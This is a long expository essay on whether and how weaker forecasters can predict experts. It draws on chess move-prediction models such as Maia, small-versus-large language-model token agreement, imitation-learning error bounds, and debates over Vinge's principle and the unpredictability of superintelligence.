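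Novices may not notice when this happens. In another experiment, reported in *Improving metacomprehension accuracy and self-regulation in cognitive skill acquisition*, de Bruin, Rikers and Schmidt (2007) found that novices learning a chess endgame could barely judge how well they understood it, while more experienced players judged their understanding better.

### What experts leave out

The historian could ask the engineer how she inspects a house. She would tell him a good deal, but some of her knowledge is tacit, meaning that it shows in her performance but she can't fully state it. Collins, quoted on the business blog Anecdote, calls riding a bicycle the standard example. A cyclist stays upright but can't explain how in a way that would let a beginner do the same.

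The engineer may also leave out things she could easily describe, such as checking for trees, because of the curse of knowledge or because she does them so often that she no longer notices. A good question would reveal that she checks for trees, and walking round a house with her would show him where she looks, but neither would fully explain how she can tell that a crack "looks old".

Reading what experts write has a similar problem. Collins points out that professionals in a field ignore some published papers, though an outsider can't tell these from the others in the same journal. A historian who read everything on cracked masonry might predict that the engineer will use a method no engineer takes seriously.

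Cognitive task analysis is a set of interview and observation methods for recovering what experts leave out when they explain their work. Typically, an interviewer goes through a past case with an expert and asks what the expert noticed at each point, what else they considered, and what would have changed their mind. Comparing several experts' accounts reveals steps that one of them forgot to mention.

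To estimate the share of steps an expert omits, a researcher needs a fuller list for comparison, and the estimate depends heavily on that list. Suppose the engineer describes six steps, and she and three colleagues together describe 15. She seems to have omitted nine of the 15, or 60%. But if her colleagues take three of those nine steps and she never does, she omitted only six of her own 12, or 50%. If all four engineers forgot to mention something she does, it won't be on the list, and the true share is higher. A video would show which steps she takes, but not what she noticed and decided to ignore.

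The share also gives every step equal weight. The historian's prediction won't suffer if she forgets to say that she parks the car, but if she forgets to mention the drains, he will probably mispredict what she does for the next half hour.

### What a non-expert can use

A forecaster who can't get the engineer's knowledge can still find out what engineers have done before. Records are most useful for adding to the options he considers. When the physicists in the 1981 card-sorting study grouped problems by method, their most common category covered only 19% of their placements, so always predicting it would have been right about one time in five. The three most common categories together covered 52%. A student who knew these figures would still often have predicted the wrong category, but he would have known to consider all three.

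Records help less when the same situation rarely comes up twice. The chess students saw the program make at least 60 moves as White, but those who only predicted were no more accurate in the second session than in the first. Reasons seem to make records more useful. The lieutenants in Hintze's study who saw the panel's rankings and reasons after each scenario later agreed with the panel more closely than those who saw neither. Since they saw both together, the study can't show how much each contributed, but the chess results suggest that the reasons mattered.

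The forecaster could also ask someone of intermediate skill, such as a junior engineer, though the evidence that this helps is mixed. The mobility specialists were perhaps slightly better than other sighted people at recognising a blind person's account, but the basketball coaches and journalists were no better than novices at predicting free throws. In Mason and Singh's study of physics problems, the graduate students were closer to the undergraduates than to the professors. So the historian should test the junior engineer's predictions on some past inspections before relying on her. He should also ask her what her senior colleague will do, or she may tell him what she would do herself.

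Finally, the forecaster can use constraints on what the expert is able to do. In the chess endgame, White never has more than 22 legal moves, and the students learned the rules in about 35 minutes. Even in the first session, students who only predicted moves named a correct one 59% of the time. They could work out every legal move from the rules, though not which moves were good. Outside games, constraints usually rule out some options but don't help the forecaster think of the ones they have missed.

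The historian could combine records with constraints. Suppose a local firm's files show that its engineers began with a gauge in 11 of 20 similar houses, a drain survey in four, a pit beside the foundations in three, and something else in two. His starting probabilities would be 55%, 20%, 15% and 10%. If he then learns that a gas pipe runs along the wall and nobody may dig there this month, he can rule out the pit and divide the other probabilities by 0.85, which gives about 65% for the gauge, 24% for the drain survey and 12% for something else.

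This assumes that engineers who would have dug a pit will choose among the other steps in the same proportions as their colleagues. Some might instead call the gas company and come back next month, so he should probably make the catch-all larger than 12%.

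## How often weaker players predict stronger players' moves

Chess players leave far better records than the historian had in the firm's files on 20 houses. Online chess sites store every position, the move played, and both players' ratings, which measure their strength. A researcher can therefore train a computer model on weaker players' moves and count how often it predicts a stronger player's move.

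### Nine models of nine skill levels

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, modeled how players of different strengths move, using games from Lichess, a free chess site where the average rating was 1525. They trained a separate neural network, called a Maia model, on 12 million games from each of nine rating bands, from 1100 to 1900. Each model predicts the move that players in its band would be most likely to make in a given position.

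They then tested every model on every band, using 10,000 new games per band, or about 500,000 positions. They left out the first ten moves of each game (five by each player), which players often know by heart, and any move by a player with less than 30 seconds left, which might be almost random. The table shows where five of the models did best.

| Model's training band | Band it predicted best | Match rate there |
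|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| 1300 | 1400 | 51.8% |
| 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| 1700 | 1800 | 52.7% |
| 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

Every model was best at predicting the moves of players near its own level and worse for players further away. The lowest match rate in the nine bands was 46%, for the 1900 model's predictions of moves by players rated 1100.

The 1100 model must have matched at least 46% of the moves of players rated 1900, because no model did worse than that on any rating band. The 1900 model matched 52.9%, so the 1100 model was at most about 7 percentage points behind. That is a small difference for a gap of 800 rating points, at which the usual rating formula gives the stronger player an expected score of about 99%.

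Both models also did far better than chance. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 as a cautious estimate of the number of legal moves in an average position, so a random guess would be right about 5% of the time. The 1900 model beat this by 48 percentage points and the 1100 model by at least 41, so the weaker model's advantage over guessing was at least about 85% as large as the stronger one's.

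### Why the 1100 model is not a novice

The 1100 model predicts the move that players rated 1100 usually make, and it wasn't built to predict stronger players. It therefore resembles a player who assumes that stronger players will do what his own group does. This is self-based prediction, but it uses a group's usual move instead of one player's own choice.

A group's most common choice can be a better prediction than a typical member's choice. Suppose 40% of weak players find the right move in a position, and the other 60% split evenly among six different mistakes. The model will predict the right move, because it is the most common one, and will match a strong player who always finds it. A weak player picked at random would match the strong player only 40% of the time. The 7 points therefore probably understate how far one weak player's own choices would fall short. But a real player knows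 that stronger players see more than he does, and might be able to allow for some of that.

Only 5% of Lichess players were rated below 1000 and 10% were above 2000, so players rated 1100 weren't complete beginners and players rated 1900 weren't the site's best. The gap between someone who has just learned the rules and a grandmaster could be much larger than 7 points.

A model of weak players may also contain information that the players lack. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a successor to Maia that imitates players of different strengths with a single network. The study used positions in which Maia-2 blundered when set to a low rating and found the best move when set to a high one. At every setting, simple classifiers that read the network's internal state detected with about 96% accuracy whether a position contained features such as a threat to a particular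 piece.

Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the network's final layer, which turns the internal state into a choice of move. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14% to 83%. Maia-2 had been reproducing weak players' mistakes even though its internal state contained the information needed to avoid most of them. This may be less true of the original 1100 model, which was not trained on strong players' games.

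### Why a small average loss can matter

Many chess moves are obvious. If a player captures a queen and the opponent can capture one back, the opponent nearly always does. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that all their models did better when the best move was much better than the second best, and they suggest this is because a lone good move is often obvious.

Easy moves like these hide differences between forecasters. Across all the rating bands, the 1100 and 1900 models predicted the same move in 65% of positions. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the 1900 model's lead of up to 7 points must come from the positions where they disagreed. If they also disagreed in 35% of the positions from 1900-rated players' games, its lead in those positions could be as large as 20 points (7 ÷ 0.35). If those positions are also the ones that decide games, the average makes the weaker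 model look better than it is.

The loss also grows when someone has to predict a plan with several steps. If each prediction has a chance p of being right, the chance of getting n predictions right in a row is pⁿ. The students who practised predicting a chess program got 58.6% of moves right, which gives them about a 4% chance of predicting six moves in a row. At 52% a move, the chance is about 4% for five moves and about 0.1% for ten. The next table compares the 1900 model's score with the lowest score the 1100 model could have had on the same players.

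| | One move | Five moves | Ten moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 model | 52.9% | 4.1% | 0.17% |
| 1100 model, at worst | 46% | 2.1% | 0.04% |

If the weaker model were 7 percentage points less accurate on each move, it would get five moves in a row right half as often as the stronger model, and ten in a row a quarter as often.

Even this is generous, because the forecaster sees the real position before each prediction, as those students did. If he wrote down a player's next five moves in advance, he would also have to predict the opponent's four replies. At 52% accuracy per move, he would get all nine right about 0.3% of the time, although some replies are forced and so easier to predict.

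### Testing the independence assumption

The calculation assumes that getting one move right tells us nothing about the next. Suppose instead that half of all five-move sequences are easy, with an 80% chance of predicting each move, and half are hard, with a 24% chance. The average is still 52%, but the chance of getting all five right is now:

(0.8⁵ + 0.24⁵) ÷ 2 ≈ 16%

That is four times the earlier figure, but the chance would go back to 4% if easy and hard moves were mixed at random within each sequence. So besides knowing that some moves are easier than others, we need to know whether the easy ones tend to occur together.

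Moves from the same stage of a chess game probably tend to be similarly hard to predict. In *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025) built simple models that predict a move from the four before it. The models were least accurate around the 50th move (counting both players' moves), in the middle of the game, when players usually have more reasonable options.

A player's earlier moves also help predict the next one, even when the forecaster can see the board. Recent moves added about 3 points to the original Maia models' match rate. Monroe and colleagues raised a small model's match rate from 54.0% to 55.4% by including the seven previous positions. *Otter* (Tarun Kumar S, 2026) reports a gain of 5.2 points from the last 20 moves and another 2.4 from the clock. One likely reason is that players follow plans. A forecaster may get several moves in a row right or miss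 them all, depending on whether they have worked out the plan.

The real chance of predicting five moves in a row is therefore probably above 4%. It can't be above 52%, because the whole sequence can't be right more often than its first move. We can't tell from these gains from history where in that range it falls, but someone could measure it by counting how often a model predicts five moves in a row in recorded games.

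### How well strong engines predict people

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also tested chess engines, which are designed to win. They tried 15 versions of Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, each limited to looking a different number of moves ahead. These matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. The best version of Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, matched 46%, the same as the worst Maia result.

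Every version of Stockfish matched strong players' moves more often than weak players' moves, so weakening it didn't make it a model of weaker people. The version that looked 15 moves ahead did 5 percentage points better on players rated 1900 than on players rated 1100. Accuracy also didn't rise or fall steadily as Stockfish looked further ahead. At their best, the versions that looked one, five and 15 moves ahead matched 39.1%, 35.4% and 41.1% of moves.

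Maia's match rate also fell by 5 to 10 points when the researchers let it search through possible continuations before predicting a move. The engines were more competitive with Maia at predicting players rated above 1900, whose moves were presumably closer to the engines' own.

### Newer models

*Matilda* (2026), a paper on a related system, describes Maia-3 as the most accurate current predictor of human moves. Monroe and colleagues, who built Maia-3, compared it with earlier models on the same 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games. The earlier models included Allie, a 2025 model that reads a game as a sequence of moves, and GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI.

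| Model | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Maia (2020), using the closest rating band | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 (2024) | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% |
| Allie (2025) | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 (2026) | 57.1% |

GPT-3.5 may have beaten Maia-2 because it saw the earlier moves of each game, while Maia-2 saw only the current position. Six years of work on the Maia models raised their prediction accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. A model that predicts 57.1% of moves correctly would get all five moves of a sequence right about 6% of the time, again assuming that the predictions are independent.

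The newest gains in prediction accuracy are largest for strong players. Monroe and colleagues attribute this to the different sources of error in predicting weak and strong players. Weak players are inconsistent, so even an excellent forecaster will often be wrong about them, and accuracy seems to level off at around 50%. Strong players are more consistent but have more sophisticated reasons for their moves, which leaves more for a more capable model to gain. Enlarging the network improved predictions of strong play several times more than predictions of weak play.

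A low match rate on experts can therefore mean either that experts vary too much for anyone to predict them or that the forecaster isn't good enough. Maia-3's accuracy falls for players rated above 2600, and Monroe and colleagues leave open whether a better model could avoid the drop. Zhong and colleagues' much simpler models, which don't have the rules of chess built in, did badly on both the weakest and the strongest players.

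Kumar's Otter matched 55.2% of moves, but in slower games than the ones used to test Maia-3, so the two figures aren't comparable. Otter's five most likely moves included the player's actual move 91% of the time, so making a short list that contains the move is much easier than naming it exactly. A forecaster who could list options that well would need to leave only about 9% probability for all other moves.

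Knowing who is playing also improves predictions. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) adapted Maia-2 to individual players using only 20 games from each, and its match rate rose from 51.4% to 53.2%. According to *Matilda*, an earlier method gained 4 to 5 percentage points but needed at least 5,000 games per player, and with about 1,000 games it often did worse than the general model. A gain of 4 percentage points is more than half the largest possible drop in the 1100 model's match rate when it predicts players rated 800 points higher.

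Knowing what players have learned may also help predict their moves. In *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess*, Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues (2025) built a model around textbook advice such as controlling the centre and getting the king to safety early. They claim a 25% improvement over Maia for intermediate players, but only in the opening, where players are most likely to follow textbook advice.

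### Small and large language models

*R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison between two language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, one about 20 times larger than the other. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The researchers gave the small model the text that the large one had written so far and checked whether it would choose the same next token. As in the Maia tests, the weaker side made each guess from a point the stronger side had actually reached.

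The small model chose a different token from the large model in 10.8% of 7.6 million cases. Some differences were trivial, such as "let us" instead of "let's". To find the differences that changed the meaning or logic, Fu and colleagues had the large model finish the sentence from each version and used a third model to judge the results.

| Type of question | Different token | Different meaning or logic |
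|---|---|---|
| Maths | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Programming | 10.3% | 4.7% |
| Question answering | 20.2% | 9.7% |
| All | 10.8% | 4.9% |

The small model would have changed the meaning at only about one token in 20, but that was nearly half of the places where it differed. The judge looked at single sentences, so these figures don't show how many differences would have changed the final answer.

When each model worked alone, the difference was much larger. On problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, the two models gave different final answers 45% of the time. The large model got 57% right and the small one 12%. Its answers to these problems averaged about 15,000 tokens. If the 2.8% rate for maths applied here, the small model would have predicted something with a different meaning in more than 400 places per answer. It also had to continue from its own mistakes, so its reasoning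 diverged further from the large model's.

Fu and colleagues then trained a program to spot where the small model was likely to go wrong and let the large model choose the token there. The pair got 55% of the AIME problems right, with the large model choosing about 12% of the tokens. Most of the small model's disadvantage came from a small share of its choices. *LightReasoner* (2025) also found that stronger and weaker models barely differ on most tokens and differ sharply on a few. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) similarly uses token-by-token disagreement to find where a basic model departs from a stronger reasoning model.

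The difficult tokens weren't spread evenly. The program used the large model more often at the start and end of each line of thought, where the next few words set a direction or determine whether another approach is tried. It is therefore a poor assumption here too that the difficulty of one token is independent of the others.

Grammar and spelling settle many tokens in advance, so the small model's match rate of 89% doesn't mean that language models are easier to predict than chess players. Both DeepSeek models had also learned from the answers of a third, larger model, so they probably agreed more than two unrelated models would. Like the 1100 chess model, the small model was making its own choices rather than trying to predict those of a more capable model.

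## Does predicting an expert require the expert's skill?

The small DeepSeek model chose the same next token as the large one 89% of the time, but it solved far fewer problems when working alone. According to Vinge's principle, a weaker forecaster can't fully predict a stronger performer, because anyone who could predict everything an expert does could do the same things and perform just as well.

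The principle is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. Vinge told Strange Horizons that his story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) was about amplifying intelligence. He never wrote the sequel he thought important, about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it, writing, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to see this as a problem for any writer who imagines a mind greater than their own, and wrote that Mark Twain could have predicted television but a dog never could.

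Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, an entry in an online reference work about AI and mathematics, quotes this passage along with a rule that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky drew from it: characters can't be significantly smarter than their authors. The word "significantly" allows for characters who are somewhat smarter. A novelist can spend a month on a reply that a detective gives in a second, and already knows who committed the murder. But a novelist can't have a character explain a working cure for a disease that nobody knows how to cure.

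Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies the same idea to real agents, using Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. If you knew exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well as it did by making those moves yourself. Deep Blue's programmers were much weaker players than their program, so they can't have known its moves in advance. Written out in full, the argument is:

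1. I can predict the expert's exact action in every situation I will face.
2. I can carry out any action I predict.
3. Therefore, I can perform as well as the expert.

If a novice could predict each of an expert's actions in time to use the prediction, and could carry out those actions, the novice would perform as well as the expert. So a novice who performs worse must be unable to predict some of the actions in time or unable to carry some of them out. In chess, anyone can move a piece, so the novice must be failing to predict some of the expert's moves in time.

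### How many actions have to escape prediction

A weaker player might predict 39 of a grandmaster's 40 moves and still lose because he got the other one wrong. The argument shows only that he can't predict all of them, so it matters how many he has to miss.

Suppose a grandmaster faces an opponent of equal strength and would score half a point per game on average, with one point for a win and half for a draw. A player rated 800 points lower would average about 0.01 against the same opponent. He decides to play whatever he thinks the grandmaster would play. Until his first wrong prediction, his game is identical to the grandmaster's, so he can only do worse in games where he makes at least one. Each of those games costs him at most one point. To end up 0.49 points behind on average, he must therefore go wrong in at least 49% of games. If he goes wrong once in each of those games and each game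 has 40 moves, his match rate is:

1 − 0.49 ÷ 40 ≈ 98.8%

Vinge's principle would allow a player 800 points weaker to predict almost 99% of a grandmaster's moves. This is an upper limit that assumes the grandmaster always makes the same move in the same position. Real chess players' match rates are close to 50%, and the principle can't explain why they are so much lower. One reason is that a position may have several good moves, and even a stronger player couldn't always tell which one the grandmaster would prefer.

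For the same reason, being hard to predict doesn't prove greater skill. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes an Arbital entry that makes this point about AI systems. A system that searches among options people rarely consider might constantly surprise them while being less competent than they are. The engineer might be just as bad at predicting which box of letters the historian will open first.

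### Predictions that nobody could act on

A basketball fan may know exactly what a professional will do at the free-throw line and still be unable to do it. The same is true of most physical skills, and of tasks for which the forecaster lacks the authority or equipment. A patient who has had the same infection five times, for example, can predict the prescription but isn't authorized to write it. In these cases, someone could predict an expert perfectly without having the expert's ability, which is consistent with the principle.

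The step also fails when the prediction is too vague to follow. "She will choose the remedy that suits the readings" might be true of every house the engineer visits, but it wouldn't help the historian repair one. Many useful predictions aren't detailed enough to serve as instructions. A householder who wants to know whether to expect builders this month, for example, doesn't need to know how deep they will dig.

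Very simple games are another exception. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* points out that in a small, closed domain we may already know the best way to play, so nobody can outplay us. For example, if two adults both know how to force a draw at noughts and crosses, neither can outplay the other, even if one is a genius. The less clever adult can be sure that the genius will block a line of two unless she can win at once. He still can't tell which corner she will start in, since she can force a draw from any of them.

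### Working through the program by hand

A reader commenting on Arbital's entry on the principle asks whether someone could predict Deep Blue by carrying out its computations on paper. In theory, someone could. But if a program examines 100 million positions a second and a person needs a minute for each, the person would have to work day and night for about 190 years to reproduce one second of the program's work.

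Arbital says that a weaker player can't predict the moves "without machine aid", but it's unclear whether this rules out a pencil. Even if a pencil is allowed, a person who works out a chess program's moves by hand is a weaker counterexample to the principle than he seems. He can predict the program only if he can also play as well as it does. If skill at chess means finding good moves with no time limit, he has become as good as the program, because he can play every move he works out. If it means playing at normal speed, he can neither predict the program in time nor match it.

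The case counts against the stronger claim that predicting a smarter agent requires being equally smart. A patient clerk could predict the program's moves by following its instructions, without knowing that they had anything to do with chess. Vinge's principle is more plausible as a claim about what someone can do than about what they understand.

Nobody can work through the engineer's thoughts on paper. At best, the historian could hire a second engineer and ask what she would do, but then his prediction would rely on her skill.

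### A claimed proof, and what stays predictable

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, presents the argument as a proof about superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition, so he concludes that nobody can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.

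How much this proves depends on what "accurately" means. Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to predict specific actions "precisely and consistently". If this standard requires getting every action right, the proof shows at most that a forecaster will miss at least one action, and the forecaster could still be right about nearly all the others. If it requires getting only most of them right, the proof fails, because a person who can make most of the same decisions may still perform far worse. Yampolskiy accepts that people may be able to predict a superintelligence better than chance.

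The proof also assumes that making the same decisions makes someone equally smart, which the example of the clerk with the pencil puts in doubt. Yampolskiy also cites two general results about computer programs. The first is Rice's theorem, which shows that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a certain way. But the theorem applies to stupid programs as much as to clever ones, and it doesn't prevent anyone from working out what a particular program will do. The second is Stephen Wolfram's claim that the only way to find out what some complex programs will do is to run them, which doesn't depend on the program's skill either.

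Yampolskiy also proposes estimating surprise as proportional to the difference in intelligence between the forecaster and the agent, a simple heuristic that he doesn't test. Surprise may grow slowly with that difference, since a gap of 800 rating points between the chess models lowered the weaker model's accuracy by at most about 7 percentage points.

In a 1993 essay, Vinge used a stronger word than "unpredictable", writing that science-fiction writers who tried to look past the arrival of superhuman intelligence found only "the unknowable". In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea and 13 did, as he describes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. An open email debate followed.

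The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that such a future would be unpredictable. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several competed, he thought we could use economics to predict some of their behaviour. He also argued that the values of a superintelligence's builders would indicate what it would turn the world into. Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, argued that the laws of physics would at least rule out some possibilities.

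Nobody can check these forecasts yet, and Bostrom's argument about values depends on the builders passing on their own. Bostrom and Yampolskiy disagree less than they seem to, because Bostrom predicts results and general patterns, while Yampolskiy denies that anyone can predict every step. In *Singularity*, a message to the debate, Vinge (1998) settled on the milder claim that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, reported that Vinge had mostly convinced him that his word "unknowable" wasn't literal.

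### Almost perfect predictions

Researchers in imitation learning, who train programs to copy an expert's actions, have shown that predicting an expert almost perfectly does not guarantee performing almost as well, even if perfect prediction would guarantee equal performance.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that a copying program's extra cost can grow with the square of the number of steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result in a simple form. Let T be the number of steps in the task, each of which costs between 0 and 1, and let e be the program's average error rate in the situations the expert gets into. Then:

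program's cost ≤ expert's cost + T²e

If the task has 40 steps and the program copies the expert correctly 99% of the time, the extra penalty can be as high as 40² × 0.01 = 16, out of a possible 40.

The program has learned only from situations that experts get into, so one mistake may put it in an unfamiliar situation, where it makes more mistakes. The next table shows how much this could add to the cost, assuming that the expert's own cost is zero and the program's average error rate in the expert's situations is 1%.

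| What happens | Average extra cost over 40 steps |
|---|---|
| Someone corrects every mistake before the next step | 0.4 |
| Mistakes are equally likely at every step, and the first one ruins the rest of the task | 7.2 |
| All the mistakes are at the first step, which the program gets wrong 40% of the time, and they ruin the rest | 16 |

The first row applies to a forecaster who predicts an expert's steps one at a time, as it did to the students who predicted the chess program's moves. If he then tries the task himself, one of the other rows may apply. Ross and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts each item in a sequence from the item before it. With an error rate of 1%, it would make 0.4 mistakes in 40 items if it were always given the correct previous item. If it had to use its own previous prediction instead, their formula gives about 6.4 mistakes.

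Someone could match an expert's choices 99% of the time and still be far worse at the task, which weakens the link between prediction and skill.

Mistakes do less damage when they are easy to correct. Suppose a wrong action adds at most u to the total cost if an expert takes over afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is at most uTe, where e is now the program's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to. With u = 2 and the same figures for T and e, the limit is 0.8 instead of 16.

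To reduce that error rate, they let the program act, asked the expert what to do in the situations it had reached, added the answers to the training data, and trained it again. They used this method to teach programs to steer in a racing game and play Super Mario Bros. To learn this way, the historian would have to inspect houses himself and ask the engineer what she would have done after each of his mistakes, as an apprentice would. But if he only wants to predict her, he can skip much of this training, because it covers situations she would never get into.

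*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that long tasks don't always make copying harder. If the expert always acts in the same way in the same situation, and the program learns from complete demonstrations with the logarithmic penalty, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

D² ≤ 2 × ln(N ÷ δ) ÷ n

D² measures how much the program's whole sequences of situations and actions differ from the expert's, and is 0 if they are the same. N is the number of rules the program could choose between, and n is the number of demonstrations. With 1,000 possible rules, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the limit on D² is about 0.02, however long the task is. But if each step needs its own rule, N grows with the length of the task, so the program needs more demonstrations.

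This doesn't contradict the older result. T²e is the product of Te, the maximum chance of a mistake anywhere in the sequence, and T, the maximum loss from a ruined sequence. The newer analysis limits the error over whole sequences directly. A forecaster who wants to know whether he could do the expert's job should therefore count how often he predicts an entire case correctly, not how often he matches single steps.

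### Outplaying the players it learned from

A program that learns to predict people can also end up more skilled than they are. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess models on Lichess games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data contained only the text of the moves and the result of each game, with no board or rules, and the models' only task was to predict the next piece of text.

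How well the models played depended on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, a model makes each move as often as it predicts the players would. Near 0, it almost always makes the move with the highest predicted probability. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The researchers estimated these ratings from 300 games per model against Stockfish.

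Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can't beat the best player it learned from if it copies the players' mixture of moves exactly. They assume that every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. The model's average result is then the average of the players' results, which can't be higher than the best player's result. Always choosing the most common move works like a majority vote, which favours the good move when players mostly make different mistakes.

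The researchers looked at moves by the model trained on players rated up to 1000, in 100 games against Stockfish's easiest level:

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's first choice | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| One of Stockfish's top five moves | 56.3% | 66.9% |
| Average chance of winning after the move | 37.8% | 40.0% |

The average gain in the chance of winning was only about 2 percentage points per move, but the gain was much larger in a few positions, which presumably decided some games.

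The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. The researchers suggest that its training data was less varied. They argue that a player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who does the same. This explanation is tentative because they measured variety only in common positions, mainly from openings and endgames.

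This doesn't refute Vinge's principle, because the models turned out to be stronger than the players they were predicting. Zhang and colleagues also say that removing mistakes gives no evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could. But the experiment shows that we can't infer a forecaster's skill from the skill of the people he predicts. A model that plays like its sources at one temperature plays better than the best of them at another, even though its estimates of which moves are likely stay the same.

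A forecaster who has no expert to ask may do better by collecting predictions from many novices and taking the most common one. This should work when the novices' mistakes are unrelated. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues simulated this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), using 100 sources that wrote about a fictional world. Each source knew only 20% of the facts and had the rest wrong, but a language model trained on all their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The wrong answers differed from source to source, so the correct answer was usually the most common.

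Real novices often share misconceptions, as Abreu and colleagues acknowledge. If a hundred historians all think of filling the crack and none has heard of a gauge, a vote among them will favour filling it. The researchers describe two other ways a model could outperform all its sources. It can rely on each source for the subjects that source knows best, but only if people write more about what they understand than about what they don't. It can also combine facts from different sources. A gardener may know that an ash tree draws a lot of water from soil, and a builder may know that clay shrinks as it dries. Someone who had listened to both could work out why the engineer asks about the tree, which neither could do alone.

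### Predicting where the expert will end up

When an expert's steps are too hard to predict, knowing the expert's goal may be enough to predict the result. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used a chess computer to explain how people reason from goals. An opponent can't work out a good program's move from its circuits, and even its designers may struggle to work it out from the code. The opponent does better to assume that the program wants to win and look for its best move. Dennett called this the intentional stance.

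An opponent can try to predict a chess expert's move by looking for the best move, but finding it takes skill at chess. A weak player can do this when the best move is obvious, such as recapturing a queen. In harder positions, a weak player will choose the move that seems best to them, which may not be the one the expert plays.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell the two apart by their moves. To predict either player's move, he would look for the best move himself, so he would make the same prediction for both in any given position. His belief that Kasparov is the better player doesn't help him predict any particular move, but it does lead him to expect Kasparov to win, and he can test that by seeing who wins.

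He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. At each junction, he can't tell which way they will turn, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. He can be confident of this without knowing where they start, but he must believe that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city.

People who rely on an expert need confidence in her aims and ability, even when they can't predict what she will do. A householder hires an engineer without knowing what she will do because he thinks she wants the house to be sound and is good at her job. Similarly, according to Arbital, Deep Blue's programmers couldn't foresee its moves, but they knew how it chose them and that it would try to win.

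### RandomBlue

Arbital uses an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue to show that someone's beliefs about how a game will end don't have to follow from their beliefs about the moves.

You are playing chess against Deep Blue, and before each of its moves you write down how likely you think each legal move is. Deep Blue is then replaced by RandomBlue, an opponent that picks each move at random using your probabilities. If you gave a bishop move 30%, RandomBlue plays it 30% of the time. You therefore have the same expectations about RandomBlue's next move as you had about Deep Blue's. But you might well beat RandomBlue, even though you expect Deep Blue to beat you.

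Your probabilities reflect how unsure you are about which move is best. Deep Blue doesn't have the same uncertainty, so it can choose a move you thought unlikely when that move is good. RandomBlue chooses such moves at random, with the probabilities you assigned. If those probabilities are accurate, both make moves you gave a 10% chance about equally often, but Deep Blue makes them in positions where they are good.

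The repair costs in the historian's table show the size of the effect. He gave a 50% chance that the engineer would fill the crack because the ground had settled, and a 50% chance that she would underpin the house because the ground hadn't. An engineer who chose between the two remedies by tossing a coin would fit that forecast perfectly.

| | Ground has settled | Ground is still moving | Average cost |
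|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer with the readings | £1,000 | £20,000 | £10,500 |
| Coin toss between the same two remedies | £10,500 | £25,000 | £17,750 |

The historian can predict that the engineer will save her client an average of £7,250 compared with the coin, but he can't predict which remedy she will choose. He knows that her choice depends on the state of the ground, but his 50% figures don't reflect that.

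The difference grows over a series of choices. Suppose a chess player faces five critical positions, each with two tempting moves, one winning and one losing. You can't tell which is which, so you give each a 50% probability. If Deep Blue always finds the winning move, it survives all five positions. RandomBlue survives all five about 3% of the time.

A surprising move should also change your expectations in opposite ways depending on which program made it. If Deep Blue makes a move you considered unlikely, the move is probably better than you realized, and you should expect to lose sooner. If RandomBlue makes the same move in the same position, its random draw has probably produced a bad move, and your chances have improved.

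This works only if you already have good reason to think that one player is strong and the other is choosing at random. An impostor could surprise the historian as often as the engineer does. If the historian didn't know who was competent, he would learn very little from a surprising action and would have to look at how their earlier repairs had turned out.

In chess, every fact that determines the best move is on the board or in the rules, so someone with unlimited time to reason could work out the best move and wouldn't need to write down 50%. In the engineer's case, no amount of reasoning would tell the historian the gauge reading.

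### How much better the expert has to be

Chess ratings turn the difference between two players into a forecast. If a player is rated d points above the opponent, the modern version of the Elo formula gives an expected score of:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

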